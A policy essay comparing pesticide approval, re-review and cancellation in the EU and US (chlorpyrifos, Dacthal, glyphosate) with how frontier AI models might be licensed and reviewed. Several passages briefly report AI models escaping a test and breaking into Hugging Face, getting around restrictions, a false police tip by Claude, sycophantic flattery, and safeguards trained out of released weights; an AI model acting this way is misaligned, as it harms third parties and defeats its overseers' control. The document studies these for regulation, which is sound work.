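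An assessment that counts only customers' use of a model, and not the developer's own, would miss harm done during testing. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

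### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models. People can then study the model, adapt it cheaply and keep their data on their own computers. They can also train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do or take the weights back.

The hazard approach fits AI models with released weights better than the risk approach does. The closest pesticide counterpart to released weights is a persistent pollutant. EU law makes no exception for negligible exposure to persistent substances, because nobody controls where they go after release, and the same reasoning applies to weights. A risk assessment could give almost no credit for filters that users can remove, so the result would depend mainly on what the model can do.

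The test would have to include what a determined user could add. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the level defined as high in OpenAI's safety policy. They also found that it could do little more in biology than models that anyone could already download.

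The main objection to a fixed cut-off is that blocking a model's release prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already freely available. It may also send users to a foreign model with weaker safeguards. A threshold should therefore take account of what is already available. But if regulators compared each model only with the last release, they might approve each small step while the total danger grew, as can happen when they judge pesticides one at a time. They could avoid this by also setting an absolute limit on certain abilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon.

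A regulator could adapt the EU's exception for closed systems to models above that limit. The developer could still offer such a model as a monitored service, and the regulator would assess the service's safeguards by risk. The exception would apply only while the system stayed closed, so the licence would have to require the developer to protect the weights from theft.

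## Reviewing a product again after approval

Farmers had used DDT, which harmed birds, and neonicotinoids, which harmed bees, for about 20 years each before regulators restricted them. Pesticide law therefore provides for re-review, in which a regulator examines an approved product again. Some approvals expire on a set date unless the regulator renews them. Others are permanent, but the regulator reviews them at set intervals. In a third approach, the regulator reviews a product again only when new evidence of harm appears. The EU relies mainly on expiry and the United States on scheduled review, and both can also act on new evidence before the next renewal or review is due.

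| | Approval that expires | Permanent approval with scheduled review | Review set off by new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU approval of active substances | US registration review | EU reviews under Article 21 of its pesticide regulation |
| Who has to start | The company, at least three years before expiry | EPA | Whoever finds the evidence, then the regulator |
| If nobody acts | Sales end | Sales continue | Sales continue |
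| Who gains from delay | The product's opponents, unless the regulator extends the approval | The company | The company |

If an approval expires, the company has to prove its case again, and it loses the approval if the evidence is inconclusive. American law also puts the burden of persuasion on the company if a proposed cancellation reaches a hearing. But EPA has to start the proceedings and present a case first, so a product stays on sale while the evidence is inconclusive. Waiting for new evidence before reviewing a product favours the seller even more, because somebody else has to produce that evidence, often at public expense.

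A company can then benefit from a delay it causes. EPA can order a manufacturer to supply new studies and can suspend the product if they do not arrive, but it does not always use that power promptly. It demanded a thyroid study of the weedkiller Dacthal in 2013 and did not receive it until 2022.

### The American 15-year cycle

In 1988 Congress ordered EPA to reassess every pesticide first registered before November 1984. EPA finished the main decisions in 2008. By then 229 of the 613 groups of related chemicals had lost their registrations, many because their makers did not think them worth the fees and new studies.

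Under the present programme, registration review, which began in 2007, EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years. The agency draws up a work plan, demands missing data, drafts a risk assessment and proposes a decision, with public comment at most stages. It can then issue an interim decision, which changes the label while the agency completes other legal duties, such as protecting endangered species. Reviewing one ingredient typically takes at least four years and sometimes more than 12.

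The first deadline was October 1, 2022. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022), published five days earlier, summarizes the status of the 726 cases then due. Each case covers one active ingredient or a group of related ones. EPA had drafted risk assessments for 685 of the cases but had issued only 151 final decisions. Another 431 cases had interim decisions, and 144 had neither.

Of the conventional pesticides on which EPA had reached a decision in its reviews, it required new measures to reduce risk for nearly 70 percent and cancelled some or all uses for 25 percent. When it acted to protect people's health, it lowered the permitted application rate in 60 percent of cases and almost always required more protective equipment or safer machinery. This suggests that most approvals need changing after 15 years. The original approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, since standards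 had risen and companies give up some uses for commercial reasons.

Congress moved the deadline to October 1, 2026. EPA (2023) blamed the delay on urgent work on disinfectants during the pandemic, lawsuits, late data from companies, and the complexity of the remaining chemicals. Environmental groups emphasize staffing more. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026), EPA's pesticide office shrank from more than 900 full-time staff in 2004 to 520 in 2026.

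The four extra years seem to have produced few final decisions. In April the Center, a conservation group, put the total at roughly 150 of the 726 cases, about the same as in 2022. That figure may be out of date, but the hardest cases were certainly still open in the autumn. On September 22, EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts* described the review of glyphosate, the country's most widely used weedkiller, as ongoing. Six days later, and three days before the deadline, EPA issued its final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in sprouting mung beans, and identified no risks from it (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*).

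In April the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would move the deadline again, to October 2031. According to *Chemical Collision* (Coppess, 2026), members first voted 280 to 142 to remove two other pesticide provisions, on lawsuits and local bans. They left the extension in. The bill had not become law when the deadline passed, and the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026), updated on November 10, still gives October 2026 as the date in current law.

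Missing the deadline has had no direct effect on what farmers can buy. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204's 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026), a letter from 30 groups, accepts that most chemicals will need more time. The groups want Congress to extend the deadlines one year at a time, and only if EPA reviews at least 100 active ingredients a year, starting with those that other countries have banned. Under their proposal, every deadline would revert to 2026 if EPA or Congress fell short.

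Yearly targets would expose delays sooner than a single date five years away. But a deadline that reverted to 2026 would put EPA in breach of the law without taking any product off sale, so manufacturers would still have no reason to hurry. Opponents would have to sue to make the agency act, as they already do when EPA leaves petitions unanswered. *AAPCO Meeting* (Messina, 2026), a set of slides by the head of EPA's pesticide office, lists two lawsuits seeking deadlines for replies to petitions from 2020 and 2021. One concerns five neonicotinoids and the other concerns 13 organophosphates, an older group of insecticides.

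### Expiry and extension in the EU

The EU usually limits a substance's first approval to ten years and its renewal to 15, but candidates for substitution, the more worrying substances that regulators hope to replace, get at most seven.

An earlier European review showed that companies will abandon many products rather than defend them. From 1993 the EU reassessed about 1,000 active substances already on sale in member states. By the end in 2009, according to the European Commission, about 250 had passed and only about 70 had failed on the evidence. The other two-thirds disappeared because companies sent no dossier, sent an incomplete one or withdrew it. Some of these substances were probably safe but sold too little to justify the studies, which is a drawback of putting the burden of proof on the seller.

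Since the present regulation took effect in 2011, 54 active substances have lost their approval because of risks to health or the environment, according to PAN Europe's *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* (2026). They include chlorpyrifos and the fungicide mancozeb, which harms reproduction and disrupts hormones. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides and has an interest in a high count. But the Commission's own evaluation of the law found that regular renewal was one of the main ways it protected health and the environment.

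Expiry dates put pressure on companies only if regulators keep to them, and for years the Commission often did not. It had the power to extend approvals and came to use it routinely, often for dozens of substances at once and for about a year at a time. The fungicide dimoxystrobin was due for renewal by 2016 but kept its approval until the EU refused to renew it in 2023. The approval of another fungicide, boscalid, was due to expire in 2018 but was still in force in 2025.

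In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in three cases that environmental groups had brought over extended approvals for dimoxystrobin, boscalid and glyphosate. It held that an extension is a temporary exception and that the Commission may not grant one automatically. The Commission has to check in each case whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for instance by sending poor data, and work out how much extra time the review needs. The rulings remove some of the reward for submitting a late or sloppy dossier, but they do not make reviews faster, and a company still keeps its approval when the regulators are late.

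### The proposal to make most approvals permanent

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a more drastic answer to the backlog. Its food and feed safety "omnibus" (Omnibus X), the tenth in a series of bills to simplify EU law, would make approval without an expiry date the norm. Approvals would still expire for candidates for substitution (about a tenth of approved substances), substances needed against a serious danger to plant health, and substances with gaps or uncertainties in their data. The Commission would periodically choose other substances for review based on new science, monitoring data or requests from national governments.

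The Commission argues that this would let regulators respond faster and put their effort where it is needed. It also expects newer substances to be safer than older ones. Focusing effort this way is sensible, because a regulator with a fixed staff has less time for substances that cause concern if it must also renew ones that nobody worries about. The American figures show how a schedule that treats every chemical alike can leave the hardest cases until last.

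The plan depends on regulators knowing in advance which substances to worry about, and their record on that is poor. PAN Europe gives two different figures, 31 and 35, for how many of its 54 substances had not been candidates for substitution. Either way, most of the substances that later lost their approval were outside the group that would automatically keep an expiry date. Some might have kept one because of gaps in their data, and new evidence might have prompted a review of others. But by PAN Europe's count, only one of the 54 lost its approval through Article 21, the existing power to reopen an approval early.

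Article 21 can do somewhat more than that single case suggests. The EU also used it to restrict neonicotinoids in 2013 and 2018, and officials need an early review less when a renewal is coming anyway. But PAN Europe complains that the Commission has sometimes declined or been slow to reopen an approval when a member state asked, and the new system would not require it to answer such requests.

Unlimited approval would also change who pays for evidence. A company seeking renewal has to meet current data requirements and search the recent literature. Without a renewal date, it would have much less reason to look for problems, and regulators would rely more on universities and public monitoring to find them. Substances with no renewal under way would receive unlimited approval without a fresh assessment. PAN Europe's French member group estimated that 49 substances, including glyphosate, would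 be in this position if the law took effect on January 1, 2027.

Scientists as well as campaigners have opposed the changes. According to PAN Europe, scientists have warned against weakening safeguards while biodiversity is collapsing and chemical pollution is getting worse. The group also cites an assessment commissioned by the Dutch parliament, which found no evidence that the changes would speed up authorisations or significantly reduce paperwork. The Commission published no impact assessment of its own, which makes its case hard to check.

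According to PAN Europe, EFSA's director told two politicians in May 2026 that about 50 more staff, with the budget to match, could clear the backlog in three years. EFSA also noted that national authorities can already reject incomplete applications and would save everyone work by doing so more often. If the staffing estimate is roughly right, the backlog is a weak reason for giving up regular renewals. But national authorities draft the first assessments, so they would have to keep pace too.

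On September 30, 2026, the member states endorsed a compromise drafted by Ireland. Ireland held the presidency of the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) acknowledges a "limited improvement" on the Commission's text but says governments still supported longer approvals, wider exceptions and longer grace periods for products that lose approval. The European Parliament must also agree to the proposal.

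### How new evidence arrives

Any re-review needs information about what happens after a product goes on sale. In the United States, a company that learns of a human death linked to its pesticide has 15 days to tell EPA. It reports less serious injuries in monthly batches and minor ones as quarterly totals. If a new study shows a toxic effect that EPA did not know about, the company generally has 30 days to report it. EU law requires companies to notify national authorities immediately of potentially harmful effects.

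These reports can accumulate without showing whether a product is safe. By mid-2020 EPA had received more than 75,000 reports about Seresto, a flea collar that contains imidacloprid and a second insecticide, including nearly 1,700 reports of pet deaths. Tens of millions of animals had worn the collar, and some of them would have died anyway. Many reports lacked the details needed to tell whether the collar was the cause. In 2023 EPA still could not settle whether the collar was safe. It kept the collar on sale but limited the approval to five years and required new warnings and more detailed incident reports.

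Reports from poison centres and doctors are another source of evidence, useful for finding acute poisoning but nearly useless for slow harm. Poison centres hear quickly about a child who has drunk weedkiller, and California requires doctors to report a suspected pesticide illness within 24 hours. But patients don't call a poison centre about a cancer that began 20 years earlier. The reports can also miss farmworkers, who may not see a doctor if they fear losing their jobs.

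Residue monitoring covers far more people. In 2022 European countries tested about 110,000 samples of food, and more than 96 percent were within the legal limits. This is good evidence that most farmers and importers comply, but it cannot show whether the limits are low enough, because the laboratories measure the chemical on the food and do not follow the people who eat it.

Alice Milner and Ian Boyd called for more ambitious oversight of pesticides in *Toward Pesticidovigilance*, a 2017 paper in *Science*. Boyd was then the chief scientific adviser to Britain's environment ministry. They argued that regulators wrongly assume a chemical that passes laboratory tests and small field trials will be harmless when farmers apply it across whole landscapes. After a medicine goes on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects and regulators look for patterns. Milner and Boyd wanted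 similar monitoring for pesticides, along with limits on the total amount in use, which most countries do not set.

The comparison with medicines is helpful but incomplete, because exposure to pesticides is harder to trace. A doctor knows which drug a patient took, when and how much, whereas a dead bee may have been exposed to a dozen chemicals on several farms. Monitoring pesticides after approval therefore requires good records of where farmers spray. Since 1990, California has required farmers to report the place, date and amount of every application. Researchers have used these records to compare the health of people who lived at different distances from sprayed fields. Most places have no records this detailed, so even a regulator that wanted to wait for new evidence would often have no way to find it.

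A regulator can also find new evidence by re-examining old data. In November 2025 EPA updated its review of whether the weedkiller paraquat evaporates from treated fields, and then ordered the manufacturers to supply more data. Farmers may keep using paraquat in the meantime.

### Review intervals for AI

The United States reviews pesticides on a 15-year schedule. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so on that schedule its first review would be due in 2034. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and was offering Mythos 5 by June. A regulator that reviewed frontier models every 15 years, or even every two, would mostly be examining models that nobody used any more.

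Existing AI rules have shorter review cycles. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, by default, to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer updates its safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would add a yearly audit. Under all of these rules, the developer writes a new document or an auditor checks its conduct, and the model stays on sale unless the authorities intervene, much as in American registration review.

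The reason for looking again also differs. A pesticide molecule stays the same after approval while scientists learn more about it. A developer can keep retraining a model under the same name, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as its surroundings change. A date on the calendar is a poor guide to when that happens, so re-review of AI would have to rely more on triggers:

- **New capabilities.** The developer trains the model further, or users find that better prompts or more computing time let it do things it failed at in the original tests.
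- **New tools.** The developer connects a model that could only write text to a web browser, a bank account or laboratory equipment.
- **New uses.** A model tested as a general assistant becomes popular for medical advice, or with children. EPA requires a separate application before a company may sell a registered pesticide for a new crop.
- **Incidents.** The model causes harm or nearly does, somebody publishes a reliable way round its safeguards, or a similar model fails in a way that this one might share.

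The EU's code already uses triggers much like these to decide when a developer must update its report. But the developer usually judges whether a change is large enough to count, and it benefits from reading the triggers narrowly, just as a pesticide company benefits from testing its product on rats that are less sensitive to it. A regulator could reduce that discretion by naming specific events in the licence, such as giving the system internet access, allowing it to spend money, or a set rise in its score on a test of hacking ability. These would all be easier to check than a "substantial" modification.

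### Reporting AI incidents

An incident can set off a review only if the regulator hears about it. The deadlines for AI developers are already as short as those for pesticide companies, or shorter:

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US pesticide law | A human death linked to the product | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
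| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

How a law defines an incident matters more than the deadlines it sets. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. This helps explain why the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police presumably would not have counted either, because it hurt nobody. Both events were warnings that a regulator would want to know about when deciding whether to review a model.

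American pesticide law handles small incidents better, by having companies report totals. An AI regulator could likewise require prompt reports of serious harm and quarterly counts of lesser events, such as models getting around restrictions. Reports of near misses would be especially useful because near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault. The quarterly counts would need to be adjusted for how much each model is used. Otherwise, a popular model will look more dangerous than an obscure one merely because more people use it, as may have happened with the flea collar.

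AI developers can produce such figures much more easily than pesticide companies can. A weedkiller manufacturer cannot see what happens in the field, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every exchange. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. However, the records belong to the developer and contain customers' private conversations, so an outside evaluator would need a way to check the developer's counts without reading everything. No such records exist for a model whose weights anyone can download.

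### Who should bear the cost of delay

An AI licence that expired after six or 12 months would keep the burden of proof on the developer. To keep selling an old model, the developer would have to test it again with current methods. A permanent licence would leave a short-staffed regulator to build a case against each model, probably after a newer one had replaced it.

Short licences would create a lot of work. If ten developers each sold four models under six-month licences, the regulator would face 80 renewals a year. EPA, with several hundred staff, reached 582 interim or final decisions in its first 15 years of registration review, or about 39 a year. AI tests are quicker than studies of rats and endangered species, but a regulator that fell behind would soon come under pressure to grant routine extensions, as the Commission did.

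Renewing related models together and limiting repeat tests to whatever had changed could reduce the workload. Congress could also adopt the General Court's rule and allow an extension only for a fixed time, and only if the developer had sent complete evidence when it was due. A developer could still apply early and benefit from the regulator's backlog, so the fees would have to pay for enough staff to decide on time.

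When the EU ends a pesticide's approval, shops stop selling it and farmers use up or return what they have. Letting an AI model's approval expire would have much less effect if its weights had been released, because people could go on running and sharing them after the developer took down its own copy. For these models, regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the decision they make before release.

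## Disputed reassessments and removal from the market

A regulator that finds a serious problem during a re-review still has to get the product off the market. In the United States, EPA can cancel a registration, which ends it permanently, or suspend it, which stops sales for a time. It may suspend a product because waiting for a cancellation would be too dangerous, or because the company has not supplied data the agency demanded. In a voluntary withdrawal, the company chooses to give up its registration. The usual European route is non-renewal, in which an approval runs out and the Commission declines to grant another.

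### How EPA removes a product against its maker's will

EPA describes the procedure for cancelling a registration when the company objects:

1. EPA weighs the risks against the benefits, or, for residues in food, asks whether it is still reasonably certain that they do no harm. It usually invites public comment, although the law does not require this.
2. EPA drafts a notice of intent to cancel. At least 60 days before issuing it, the agency sends the draft to the Secretary of Agriculture, with an analysis of the effect on farming, and to a panel of scientific advisers.
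3. EPA issues the notice with its reasons. If nobody affected asks for a hearing within 30 days, the cancellation takes effect.
4. If the company wants a hearing, an administrative law judge holds what amounts to a trial, with written testimony and cross-examination. Farmers and environmental groups may join in. The company has to prove that the product deserves its registration.
5. The losing side can appeal to EPA's appeals board, which makes the agency's final decision. The board must consider restrictions short of cancellation and the effect on crops and food prices.
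6. An opponent who took part in the hearing has 60 days to challenge the decision in a federal court.

The company can keep selling the product during cancellation proceedings unless EPA suspends it. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) assumes that a cancellation hearing takes at least 18 months. To suspend a product, the agency must find an "imminent hazard", which means serious harm is likely before the proceedings end. The company can demand a hearing on that question too, which takes about four months. If four months is too long, EPA can issue an emergency order that stops sales immediately, before any hearing. The order lapses unless EPA begins cancellation within 90 days.

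For food crops there is another route. EPA can revoke the residue limits, and anyone may petition it to do so.

### Bans and voluntary withdrawals

EPA rarely goes through the whole cancellation procedure. In a 2019 paper, *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides*, Nathan Donley of the Center for Biological Diversity found that EPA had almost stopped cancelling pesticides without the manufacturer's consent, and that most removals were voluntary. Donley also compared the status of more than 500 farm pesticides in the US, the EU, Brazil and China. The EU had banned or was phasing out 72 pesticides that American farmers could still use outdoors, compared with 17 in Brazil and 11 in China. In 2016 American farmers applied 322 million pounds of the pesticides on the EU list, over a quarter of all the pesticide they used.

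The EU applies hazard cut-offs that US law lacks, so the 72 pesticides do not amount to 72 American mistakes. Weight is also a poor measure of danger, and a few heavily used products, such as the weedkiller atrazine, make up much of the total. Donley's finding about consent is more useful for understanding how removal works. A company that can keep selling during a long hearing has leverage over which uses it gives up and how long it may sell its stocks.

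Pesticide makers withdraw products voluntarily for many reasons, from weak sales to the threat of a ban. The withdrawal of the weedkiller Dacthal was called voluntary, although its maker gave it up 13 days after EPA had banned all sale and use.

### Chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos has been on the American market since 1965. Its makers agreed in 2000 to end almost all household uses, but farmers kept spraying it, and by 2017 it was the country's most widely used conventional insecticide.

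| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Two environmental groups petition EPA to revoke all residue limits for chlorpyrifos. |
| 2015 | A federal appeals court orders EPA to respond. EPA proposes to revoke all the limits. |
| March 2017 | EPA denies the petition, two months after a change of president. |
| January 2020 | The EU ends its approval. |
| Late 2020 | EPA proposes to keep 11 uses, in certain states only. |
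| April 2021 | The court gives EPA 60 days to revoke the limits or change them to levels it can call safe. |
| August 2021 | EPA revokes all the limits. |
| November 2023 | Another appeals court strikes down the revocation, and the limits return. |
| December 2024 | EPA proposes to revoke the limits again, except for 11 crops. |

Nearly 14 years passed between the petition and the revocation, and missing data explain little of the delay. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), which set the 60-day deadline, the Ninth Circuit found that EPA had spent more than a decade gathering evidence of harm. The agency had repeatedly admitted that it could not be reasonably certain the limits were safe. There was a real scientific dispute about how much weight to give studies of children exposed before birth. But the court held that EPA may leave a limit in place only if it finds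 the limit safe, so unresolved doubt counts against the pesticide. Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the law on who bears the burden of doubt and had overridden EPA's technical judgement. He also warned that the deadline was so short it would probably decide the outcome.

He seems to have been right about the deadline. In 2020, EPA had found that 11 uses would probably be safe if all the others stopped. In 2021, given 60 days and ordered not to gather new facts, it added up the exposure from every use that was then legal, found the total too high and revoked everything. For illustration, suppose the safe total was 100 units, all uses together came to 150, and the 11 uses came to 60. EPA compared the safe total with the 150 rather than the 60.

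Nearly two dozen farm groups and a manufacturer challenged the decision in another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. Judge Stras's opinion in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* relied on the statute's requirement that EPA consider "anticipated" exposure. The court reasoned that because EPA was about to end the other uses, it should have anticipated 60 units of exposure and considered a partial ban. EPA replied that the manufacturers should have cancelled the riskier uses first, but the court held that the agency had to allow for the effects of its own actions. The court found only that EPA had wrongly ruled out a narrower ban, not that chlorpyrifos was safe. Chervenak (2025) criticises the ruling in *Incorrect & Pernicious*.

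Politics best explains the 2017 reversal. A year earlier, EPA's own assessment had acknowledged health problems at exposures the agency had previously considered safe. One person interviewed by The Intercept (2021) blamed the delay on pressure from farm-state senators and a lack of support in the White House and Congress. Such pressure was likely because so many growers relied on the product. After 2021, legal procedure became the main cause of delay, as one court required a quick decision and another struck that decision down as too crude.

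The manufacturers have since asked EPA to cancel all food uses except the 11, which include apples, citrus, soybeans and wheat. EPA (2024) estimated that this could cut the amount applied by 70 percent compared with past use. California, New York and at least three other states prohibit chlorpyrifos altogether. EPA planned to issue an interim decision in its wider review during 2026. In a letter, Rep. Fischbach's office pressed the agency to give growers the access that the Eighth Circuit "dictated", although the court had only sent the decision back to EPA.

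The EU was also slow, and extended the approval more than once during its review. But because the approval was due to expire, officials could end it without a petition or separate cancellation case. Non-renewal still depends on governments agreeing to act. PAN Europe complains in *More delay in EU's protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) that EU pesticide meetings had been at a standstill for over a year. The only ban from the September meeting was on buprofezin, one of the substances whose makers had left a brain study out of the European dossier.

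In May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that the United States has never ratified, agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos worldwide. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports that negotiators started with seven exemptions and ended with 22. The exemptions have time limits. According to COLEAD, an organisation that works on farm trade, the listing was to take effect on October 9, 2026.

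### Dacthal

Vegetable growers used Dacthal, also called DCPA, to stop weeds coming up among broccoli, cabbages and onions. The EU refused to approve it in 2009. AMVAC was its only manufacturer in the United States.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | EPA orders AMVAC to supply more than 20 studies, including one of the thyroid in young animals. |
| January 2016 | The studies fall due. The thyroid study and several others do not arrive. |
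| April 2022 | EPA gives notice that it will suspend the product over the missing data. |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study. |
| May 2023 | EPA publishes an assessment that finds risks to fetuses. |
| August 2023 | EPA suspends the product because other studies are still missing. |
| November 2023 | AMVAC supplies enough data, and EPA lifts the suspension. |
| August 6, 2024 | EPA issues an emergency order against all sale and use. |
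| October 22, 2024 | EPA cancels the registrations with AMVAC's agreement. |

In the study that had been missing, a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day changed thyroid hormone levels in rat fetuses, while 10 milligrams did not affect their mothers' thyroids. Low thyroid hormone before birth can permanently impair a child's brain development. The usual safety margin is hundredfold, but EPA estimated that workers who handled Dacthal could absorb up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than twice a dose that had affected rat fetuses.

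A pregnant worker exposed to the weedkiller would not have felt ill, and nobody would later have traced her child's learning difficulties to it. Protective clothing did not reduce the risk enough, and residues in a treated field could stay at unsafe levels for 25 days or more.

Missing data caused the delay until 2022, and EPA shares the blame with AMVAC. The agency waited more than six years after the deadline before threatening to suspend the product, a step that EPA (2024) calls "very rarely used". AMVAC delivered the thyroid study four months later, so the threat would probably have worked in 2016 too.

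After that, procedure and negotiation took two years. EPA lifted its suspension in November 2023, six months after publishing evidence of a danger to fetuses, because the suspension concerned only the missing paperwork. AMVAC then offered new restrictions, such as buffer strips and limits on how much one worker could handle, but EPA concluded that no practical combination would be enough. AMVAC also said it had stopped selling the product, but EPA could not enforce this, and growers still had supplies.

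EPA also had to weigh what growers would lose. It estimated that kale and bok choy growers could lose up to 20 percent of their revenue because they had few other weedkillers. Broccoli growers who could hire people to weed by hand would lose about 1 percent, and the effect on shoppers would be small. Some growers therefore depended on the product, but their dependence was too limited to keep it on the market.

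The emergency order was the first in almost 40 years. AMVAC told EPA on August 19 that it would give up its registrations, so there was no cancellation hearing. The final cancellation came 11 weeks after the order and 11 years after the original request for data. EPA could act so quickly partly because its evidence was strong, and partly because the product had one maker and a modest market.

### Glyphosate

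Glyphosate has had repeated reassessments on both sides of the Atlantic and remains on sale in both markets.

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | EPA begins its review. |
| 2016 | Governments cannot agree on renewal, and the Commission extends the approval. | |
| 2017 | Renewal for five years | EPA's draft assessment finds that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. |
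| 2020 | | EPA issues an interim decision that keeps glyphosate on sale. |
| 2022 | The review runs late, and the Commission extends the approval by a year. | A court strikes down the human health part of the decision, and EPA withdraws the rest. |
| 2023 | Renewal for ten years | |
| 2026 | | EPA searches the literature again and signs a research agreement with the health department. |

National governments vote on pesticide approvals in the EU, and a proposal needs support from at least 55 percent of the countries, representing at least 65 percent of the population. In 2017 the Commission initially wanted a much longer renewal for glyphosate but settled for five years. Eighteen countries voted in favour, nine voted against and one abstained. Germany's vote was decisive, and its agriculture minister cast it against the wishes of the environment minister. In 2023 two votes failed to produce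 the required majority for or against renewal, so the decision fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval.

In the United States, the Ninth Circuit ruled in June 2022 that EPA had not properly supported its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, in part because the agency had departed from its own guidelines for judging tumours in animals. The court also gave EPA until October to reconsider the environmental part of its decision. EPA said it could not finish in time and withdrew the entire interim decision. The withdrawal did not affect sales, because the registrations did not depend on the review.

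EPA's agreement with the health department dates from September 22, 2026. *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (Aidala, 2026) explains that the two agencies will share information, identify gaps and expand research into health effects. A joint working group will include government toxicologists from outside EPA. EPA keeps sole authority over the registration and will decide how much weight to give the health department's contribution. In August, EPA planned to complete its updated assessment in late 2026, but it now expects to finish in early 2027.

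The dispute over glyphosate has lasted mainly because experts still disagree about the cancer evidence, even though it is one of the most studied pesticides. Legal procedure added several years in the United States, and politics influenced the length of the first European renewal. The effect of economic dependence is harder to trace in any one decision, but many American farmers grow crops engineered to survive glyphosate, and a regulator would need very strong evidence to withdraw the weedkiller.

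People who want faster action can ask a court to make EPA answer a petition. The Environmental Working Group (2026), a campaign group, did so in April 2026 after about seven years without an answer to a petition about glyphosate on oats. EPA had been putting off its answer until the wider review was complete. That same month, the Ninth Circuit (2026) considered a similar request about a petition on organophosphates. It said that four years was shorter than the delays it generally found unreasonable; in earlier cases it had acted after six to eight years. It also noted that Congress had given EPA more time for its reviews.

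### Stocks already sold

When EPA cancels a pesticide, it has to deal with the containers already in shops and barns. If it sees no serious risk, it usually lets the manufacturer keep selling for another year and lets farmers use up what they have. After the chlorpyrifos rulings, the agency allowed sales of some cancelled products until April 30, 2025 and use until June 30, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. EU countries may allow up to six months for sales and another year for use, but for chlorpyrifos the Commission allowed three months at most.

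EPA banned the use of existing Dacthal stocks immediately. AMVAC organised a return programme to collect the product from warehouses and farms (EPA, 2024). A recall like this prevents another season of exposure, but it costs more and relies on growers to hand over something they paid for. Until 1988 EPA generally had to compensate manufacturers for stocks of pesticides that it suspended and then cancelled, which gave it a financial reason to hesitate.

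A ban may also move a product to other markets. European companies can still make and export many pesticides that EU farmers are not allowed to use. According to Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026), this trade is growing.

### Substitutes that prove harmful

Farmers who lose a pesticide still need to control the pest. After DDT, they switched to methyl parathion and other organophosphates. From the 1990s they replaced many organophosphates with neonicotinoids, which are much less poisonous to people but turned out to harm bees. Companies then offered sulfoxaflor, which acts on the same target in an insect's nervous system as neonicotinoids do. In 2022 the EU restricted sulfoxaflor to greenhouses to protect bees.

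The switch to neonicotinoids has probably spared many farmworkers from poisoning. But each replacement solved a known problem and brought another that people had not looked for. EPA looked at the alternatives to Dacthal before removing it, but mainly to estimate what growers would lose. One alternative, bensulide, is an organophosphate, like chlorpyrifos.

A voluntary change can have the same effect. From 2023 Bayer replaced glyphosate in the Roundup it sold to American home gardeners, saying it wanted to avoid lawsuits and had no concerns about safety. Some of the new versions contain diquat, whose approval the EU declined to renew in 2018. EPA's daily limit for diquat is less than a hundredth of its limit for glyphosate. The risk may be small because gardeners are exposed to much less than farmers. But someone who bought Roundup out of habit could easily miss the change.

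### Switching off a hosted AI model

Most people use frontier models through the developer's own computers. The developer can withdraw such a model within hours, faster than any regulator can clear a pesticide from farms, because customers have no leftover stock. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began reversing it about three days later. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline on the day the government restricted them.

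A hosted model is also easier than a pesticide to restrict without a complete ban. EPA had to work out on which crops and in which states chlorpyrifos could still be used safely, and it relies on farmers to obey the label. A developer can turn off a model's internet access or block questions about viruses for every customer at once. A licensing law could require officials to consider such restrictions before a ban, as the Eighth Circuit required of EPA, provided they could still suspend the whole model while working out the details.

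A developer that switches off public access to a model still has the weights and can keep using the model internally unless the order forbids that too. Other developers may also have trained their own models on its answers.

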